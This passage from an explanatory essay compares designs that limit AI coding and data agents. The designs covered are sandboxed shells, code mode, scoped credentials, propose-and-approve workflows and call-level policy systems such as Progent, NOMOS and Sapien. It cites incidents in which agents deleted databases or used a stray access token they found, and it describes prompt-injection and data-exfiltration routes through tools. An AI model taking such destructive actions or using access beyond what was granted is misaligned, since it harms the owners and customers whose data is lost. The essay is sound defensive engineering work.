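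The four accidents give little support to the hypothesis as it applies to developers. Crane, Grigorev and the developers in the Prisma and junction cases had all given an agent access that put their own data at risk. Crane's customers and Grigorev's students suffered too, but both men had strong reasons to prevent the accidents and still didn't.

The evidence on vendors is mixed. Railway made API deletions recoverable after Crane's accident but not after another customer's loss eleven days earlier. It may have been responding to publicity more than to its customers' losses, or the second loss may have persuaded it that the first wasn't a fluke. The makers of coding agents have spent money on sandboxes and classifiers. Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code's was off by default in May 2026. If the two companies face similar liability, something else must explain the difference.

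Developers could also underestimate the danger because accidents are rare. If an agent with a shell caused a disaster in one job out of 2,500, a developer who had given it 500 jobs would have an 82% chance of never having seen one. The developer would notice the time saved every day. Even a developer who would bear the whole loss could reasonably conclude from experience that the shell was safe.

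## How can a system combine a shell with narrow tools?

A developer who wants a shell's flexibility can often give an agent open-ended power over things the company can replace and limited power over everything else. Four designs do this, and one system can use several of them.

### A shell on a copy, narrow tools on the live system

For the shop, this design would work as follows:

1. Every night a program copies the orders into a database inside a sandbox, leaving out customers' names and addresses.
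2. The agent gets a shell in the sandbox, with no network access and no password for the live database.
3. To change an order, the agent calls `cancel_order` or another narrow tool, which the harness runs outside the sandbox.
4. The tool looks up the order in the live database and applies its usual checks.

If the agent empties the copy, the shop can make another in a few minutes. The agent can do no more damage to the live orders than it could with the narrow tools alone. But it can work out, for example, which supplier's orders are most often cancelled by customers, a question no narrow tool answers.

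Vercel's data agent has a similar design, with a shell that works on a copy of the documentation and a separate tool for SQL queries. If the SQL tool's database account is read-only, neither a bad shell command nor a bad query can change the company's data.

The sandbox's copy is always slightly out of date, so an order that looks unpaid there may have been paid this morning. `cancel_order` catches this, but it can't catch a mistake in the analysis. Suppose a supplier fails and an employee asks the agent to cancel the affected orders, but the agent's script selects another supplier's orders. A staff version of `cancel_order` has no logged-in customer to check against, so it would cancel the wrong orders until it reached the daily limit.

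The combined system can also expose private data. Leaving out the name column doesn't remove a name that a customer typed into a delivery note. The shell can't send that note anywhere, but the agent might pass it to an email tool.

### Programs that can call only approved functions

With ordinary tool calls, the model has to write a separate call for each order and read every reply. In September 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published a way around this. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, describe an agent that writes programs, but whose programs can affect the outside world only by calling the tools a developer has connected:

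1. The harness reads the description of each connected MCP tool and turns it into a function in TypeScript, a common programming language.
2. The model sees these functions and a single tool, which runs code.
3. The model writes a program, and the harness runs it in an isolate, a lightweight sandbox that starts in milliseconds. Any attempt to open a network connection directly causes an error.
4. When the program calls one of the functions, the call goes back to the harness, which adds the access key and passes it to the real tool.
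5. The model reads only what the program prints.

For the shop, such a program might look like this:

```
for (const id of overdueOrders) {
    const order = await shop.get_order({ order_id: id });
    if (order.status === "unpaid") {
        await shop.cancel_order({ order_id: id });
    }
}
```

The model can write any loop or condition, but it can change an order only through `cancel_order`, so the tool's limits still apply. The access keys never enter the isolate, so the program can't print them. In an isolate, the agent at PocketOS would have had no files to search for a stray token.

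Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published that November, describes nearly the same design but presents the tools as files that the agent opens when it needs them. In its example, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The program can also move data between tools without showing it to the model. A model making ordinary tool calls might have to process another 50,000 tokens to attach the transcript of a two-hour meeting to a customer's record, because the text passes through the model twice. Keeping text out of the model's context should also reduce prompt injection, because any instructions hidden in that text never reach the model.

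Neither post reports how often agents finished their tasks with and without the design. Cloudflare still turned the design on by default for its MCP portals, which put several servers behind one address, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

This design limits a program only as much as the functions it can call. One function in Varda and Pai's example, `fetch_generic_url_content`, fetches a page from any web address. A program that can't open a connection itself could still send data out by calling this function with the data in the address. The developer therefore has to review the functions as carefully as a list of ordinary tools.

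A single program can also make thousands of calls, so a limit of 100 tool calls barely restricts an agent if the harness counts each program as one call. The harness has to count the function calls inside the program and apply any approval rules to them too. Anthropic warns that running an agent's code requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

### A generic tool with a limited credential

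Writing a function for every operation is impractical on a large platform. Cloudflare's API has more than 2,500 endpoints (addresses that accept requests), and describing each as a tool would take 1.17 million tokens. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same main title, describes a server that covers them all with two tools and about 1,000 tokens. `search()` runs the agent's code against a description of the API, and `execute()` runs code that sends requests to the API.

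Both tools are generic, so the credential limits what the agent can do. When users connect an agent, they select the permissions to grant, and the server issues a token with only those permissions. The agent's code runs in an isolate that by default has no files and can send network requests only to the API. If the user didn't grant permission to edit a site's addresses, no program the agent writes can edit them.

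Bechard and colleagues found that a generic API tool matched a shell. If that holds on other platforms, this design keeps nearly all of an agent's capability. Its protection depends on which permissions the service offers. A permission usually allows a kind of operation without limiting how many times the agent can perform it, so an agent that can edit one record can often edit all of them. Carey mentions no cap on the number of changes. PocketOS couldn't have used this design to rule out deletion, because Railway offered no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation.

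A service can also limit amounts. In the simulated system that Stettler and colleagues tested, the server rejected refunds above $500 even when the agent had the refund tool, and no refund above the limit went through. The shop could similarly give the agent's key a daily quota for cancellations and no right to issue refunds.

If a service offers only broad tokens, a developer can put a small program in front of it that holds the token and forwards only requests on an approved list. The program has to check the part of each request that specifies the operation. In the PocketOS accident, `volumeDelete` was in the body of the request, so a program that checked only the address would have missed it.

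### Proposing a change and applying it

Some changes are too large or too unusual for any of these limits. The agent can still prepare them if someone else applies them. To cancel 600 orders after a supplier fails, the steps might be:

1. The agent calls `propose_cancellations(order_ids, reason)`, which saves the list and changes nothing.
2. Ordinary code looks up the orders and calculates their number, total value and supplier.
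3. An employee reads this summary and approves that exact list, using an account the agent can't use.
4. A separate program checks each order again, copies it to the archive and cancels it. If the list has changed since the approval, the program stops.
5. After 30 days, another program deletes the archived copies.

The summary comes from the live database, not the agent's explanation, so it would show the mistake with the wrong supplier. If the employee misses the mistake, delayed deletion gives the shop another chance to catch it.

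The agent must not be able to accept its own proposal, as Railway's `accept-deploy` tool might allow. Even when a person has to accept it, the protection depends on that person reading the summary, and Grigorev approved a proposal that destroyed his database. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single commands, so employees may give one summary of 600 cancellations more attention than 600 prompts. They will give each summary less attention if they see 30 a day.

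Delay doesn't suit every operation. The shop can delay a deletion for a month, but a customer won't wait that long for a refund. Delaying a deletion also means keeping data that a customer may have asked the shop to erase.

### Rules for each call

In all four designs, something has to decide whether a particular call may run. Developers can write that decision into each tool, or keep it in a separate list of rules that the harness checks. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, created a language for such rules. Each rule states whether it allows or forbids, which tool it covers, what must be true of the parameters, and optionally what happens when the harness blocks a call. In slightly simplified form, the rules for one customer's conversation might be:

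```
allow  cancel_order  when { order_id == 1042 }
allow  refund_order  when { order_id == 1042 }
forbid refund_order  when { amount > 100 }, fallback: ask the user
```

Progent checks every call just before it runs, applying the "forbid" rules first. It allows a 60-euro refund on order 1042 but refers a 150-euro refund to the user. A call to cancel order 1043 matches no rule, so Progent blocks it by default and returns an error the agent can act on.

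Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. This reintroduces the risk that planted text will influence the rules. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions permits anything another doesn't. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

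```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Any other update needs approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in material for banking, travel and office tasks, only 6% of updates needed it. Shi and colleagues' main result comes from runs that approved every update automatically, so the guarantee did not apply. In those runs, successful attacks still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

It is less clear how much task success drops. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, cite a drop of about three percentage points from Progent's own results, but they measured a larger drop when they ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also tested their own system, NOMOS, which turns a company's written policy into a fixed set of rules before the agent starts.

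| Test | Rules | Tasks completed | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, all areas, GPT-4o | None | 79.4% | 39.9% |
| | Progent | 76.3% | 1.0% |
| Yu, Kim and Choi, banking only, Gemma 4 26B | None | 79.2% | 46.5% |
| | Progent | 62.5% | 5.6% |
| | NOMOS | 70.8% | 0.0% |

The banking success rates represent 38, 30 and 34 successes out of 48, from 16 tasks with no attack, each run three times. The difference between Progent and NOMOS could easily be chance. Yu, Kim and Choi also built the system that did better, and they used a fairly small model to write Progent's rules. Together the two tests suggest a drop in task success of between three and 17 percentage points, depending on the model and the work.

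In one failure, a user asks the agent to "pay the bill, like last month", without naming an account. Rules drafted from that request can't specify the recipient, so an attacker's account number gets through. NOMOS blocks the attacker because it allows payments only to people the user named or has dealt with before. But when the correct account number appears only in the bill, the same rule blocks the legitimate payment.

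Badly written rules can block much more than intended. Yu, Kim and Choi had a model extract rules from an airline's policy, and 37% of the candidate rules had structural faults. In one, "authenticate the user before any action" became a ban on all tools until the user was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication. NOMOS checks for such faults before it uses the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* makes a related criticism of Progent, that its guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete.

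Fixed rules can succeed where the model-based checker tested by Sah and colleagues mostly failed. On a newer version of the same airline benchmark, NOMOS used fixed rules to reduce the share of changes that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as without it. NOMOS checks the rules using only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

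### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Many sensible rules can't be checked from the current call alone. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents (2026)* separates policies by the information they require. A limit of 100 euros per refund requires only the call itself. A rule that the agent may refund only an order it has looked up requires the history, and a rule about the past hour also requires the time. Structural rules can't be used to check whether a reply is misleading, because that depends on the meaning of the text.

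Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a policy system from Google, write the permitted sequence of calls as a pattern. For a refund, it might be:

```
get_order@x . refund_order(order_id=PREDICATE(same_order),
                           amount=PREDICATE(within_price))
```

The agent has to call `get_order` first, and Sapien stores the reply as `x`. Two short functions then check that the refund is for the same order and no larger than the order's price. A model writes the pattern from the user's request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. Each Progent rule covers a single call, so Progent has to ask a model to revise its rules when a tool returns new information.

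Tiffany and colleagues report task success within a few percent of an unrestricted agent's. To measure safety, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any sequence of calls allowed by the patterns would achieve the attack. This is close to the worst-case measure D. The patterns ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. Because up to 38% of attacks on the longer tasks remained possible, a developer who needs a firm limit would still have to put it in the tool or the account.

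Sapien also doesn't determine which permitted actions need a person's confirmation. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this depends on whether the action is reversible and how much risk the user accepts, and that neither is clear from the request. They leave the decision to a later check. *Agentao (2026)* describes a harness where such a check could run. Every call ends in "allow", "ask" or "deny", and fixed safety checks run before the ordinary rules, so a user's broad permission can't override those checks.

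These rules do little to control a shell if they check only the text of each command, for the same reason that command lists fail. *ActPlane (2026)* enforces its rules in the operating system, where they also apply to programs that a command starts. A coding agent translated all 607 policies in the paper's collection into rules that compiled, though a rule that compiles can still forbid the wrong thing. Each translation cost about three cents, compared with an estimated $11 for a human engineer.

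### Assigning each operation

A developer can choose a design for each operation based on how often people need it, how much harm it could do at worst, and whether anyone can undo it.

1. List a month's requests and count how many need each operation.
2. For each operation, estimate the worst case over a day, with whatever limits a tool or server could enforce. The average case isn't enough.
3. Check whether somebody can undo it, how long they have, and whether the agent could destroy the means of undoing it.
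4. If the operation only reads or computes, give the agent a shell on a copy without sensitive data.
5. If people need it often and the limited worst case is affordable, write a narrow tool. Set the limit lower if nobody can undo the operation.
6. If people need it rarely, or its worst case is too large, let the agent propose it and a person apply it. If it is both ruinous and irreversible, keep it away from the agent.
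7. Look for harmful combinations of tools, then repeat the count after a few months. An operation that has become common may deserve its own tool.

The table applies this to an invented month of 200 requests at the shop, fewer than the earlier examples imply, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Operation | Requests | Worst case with limits | Can the shop undo it? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report an order's status | 65 | One customer's order details per call | No | Narrow tool with a login check |
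| Cancel an unpaid order | 60 | About 4,000 euros a day | Yes, for 30 days | Narrow tool |
| Change a delivery address | 30 | 20 parcels a day, about 1,600 euros | Until the parcel leaves | Narrow tool |
| Refund up to 50 euros | 15 | 10 refunds a day, 500 euros | No | Narrow tool with a low daily limit |
| Answer a new question about sales | 12 | Loss of the copy | Yes | Shell on a copy |
| Change the items in an order | 16 | One order per approval | Usually | Agent proposes, employee applies |
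| Correct or erase many records | 2 | The whole table | Not always | Employee only |

Narrow tools cover 170 of the 200 requests. If the shop got a hundred requests a month to change the items in an order, it would make sense to write a tool for that too. On a platform like Cloudflare's, with thousands of operations that are each needed only occasionally, a generic tool with a limited credential would replace many of the rows.

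### When would full SQL access pay?

Suppose instead that the shop gave the agent full SQL access so that it could handle the remaining 30 requests. If each is worth 20 euros, the access earns 600 euros a month. If it also makes a 500,000-euro loss possible, it pays only when the monthly probability p of that loss satisfies:

```
p × 500,000 < 30 × 20
p < 0.0012, or 0.12%
```

That is one loss in about 833 months, or 69 years. The agent would also have SQL access during the other 170 requests, so the tolerable rate is at most one loss in about 167,000 requests. Iyer and Babu's method would hide the SQL tool until a request needs it, reducing the number of conversations in which the agent could do damage with it.

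Restorable backups change the answer a great deal. Suppose a backup cuts the cost of an accident to 20,000 euros, for a day's missing orders and the time to restore the rest. The access then pays if p is below 3%. But a backup can't recall customer data that the agent has sent to a stranger, and the agent might delete the backup too. If one accident in ten still costs the full 500,000 euros, the average accident costs 68,000 euros:

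```
0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 500,000 = 68,000
600 / 68,000 = 0.88%
```

Nearly three-quarters of that average comes from the one in ten accidents that the backup doesn't fix. Testing whether the agent's account can reach the backups may therefore help more than making restores faster.

The calculation so far overstates the value of SQL access because it assumes that all 30 requests would otherwise be left undone. With the choices in the table, the agent answers the 12 sales questions using the copy and prepares the 16 order changes for an employee to approve. If each approval takes four euros' worth of the employee's time, SQL access would save 64 euros on approvals and earn 40 euros from the last two requests, for a total of 104 euros a month. The break-even probability would then fall to about 0.02% without backups, or 0.15% with the imperfect backups.

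The shop has no good way to tell whether its real probability is below any of these figures. At the usual 95% confidence level, a year without an accident is compatible with a monthly probability as high as 22%. To show that the probability was below 0.12%, the shop would need about 2,500 months without a loss. It could pool its records with thousands of similar shops, but published accident reports don't include a count of the months without accidents. The agent's model will probably also change several times a year, and an attacker who finds a new trick can raise the probability overnight.

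Average losses also don't account for whether the shop could survive a large loss. If losing 500,000 euros would close it, the owner should require the probability of that loss to be much lower than the break-even figure.

### Local work and trust boundaries

Malik and colleagues at Microsoft recommend a shell for local work and MCP across trust boundaries, which is simpler than these designs. They count files, builds, text processing and Git on a local project as local work, and reserve MCP for outside services, production databases, cloud resources and anything that needs credentials or an approval. They call the choice between the two a "false dichotomy", and the four designs support this view. The design that combines a shell on a copy with narrow tools for the live system follows their recommendation almost exactly.

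The recommendation works less well for Cloudflare's `execute()`. Because this is an MCP tool, using it for cloud resources follows the recommendation exactly, but only the token's permissions limit what the agent's programs can change in those resources.

Local tasks aren't reliably safe either. The junction accident began with the deletion of a local test copy, a job the recommendation gives to the command line, and PocketOS's agent found its token on the developer's own machine. In both cases, a shell meant for low-risk work could reach something valuable.

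Whether the company could replace everything the shell can reach is a better test than location. By that test, the live files in the junction accident needed protection even though they were on the same disk as the copies.
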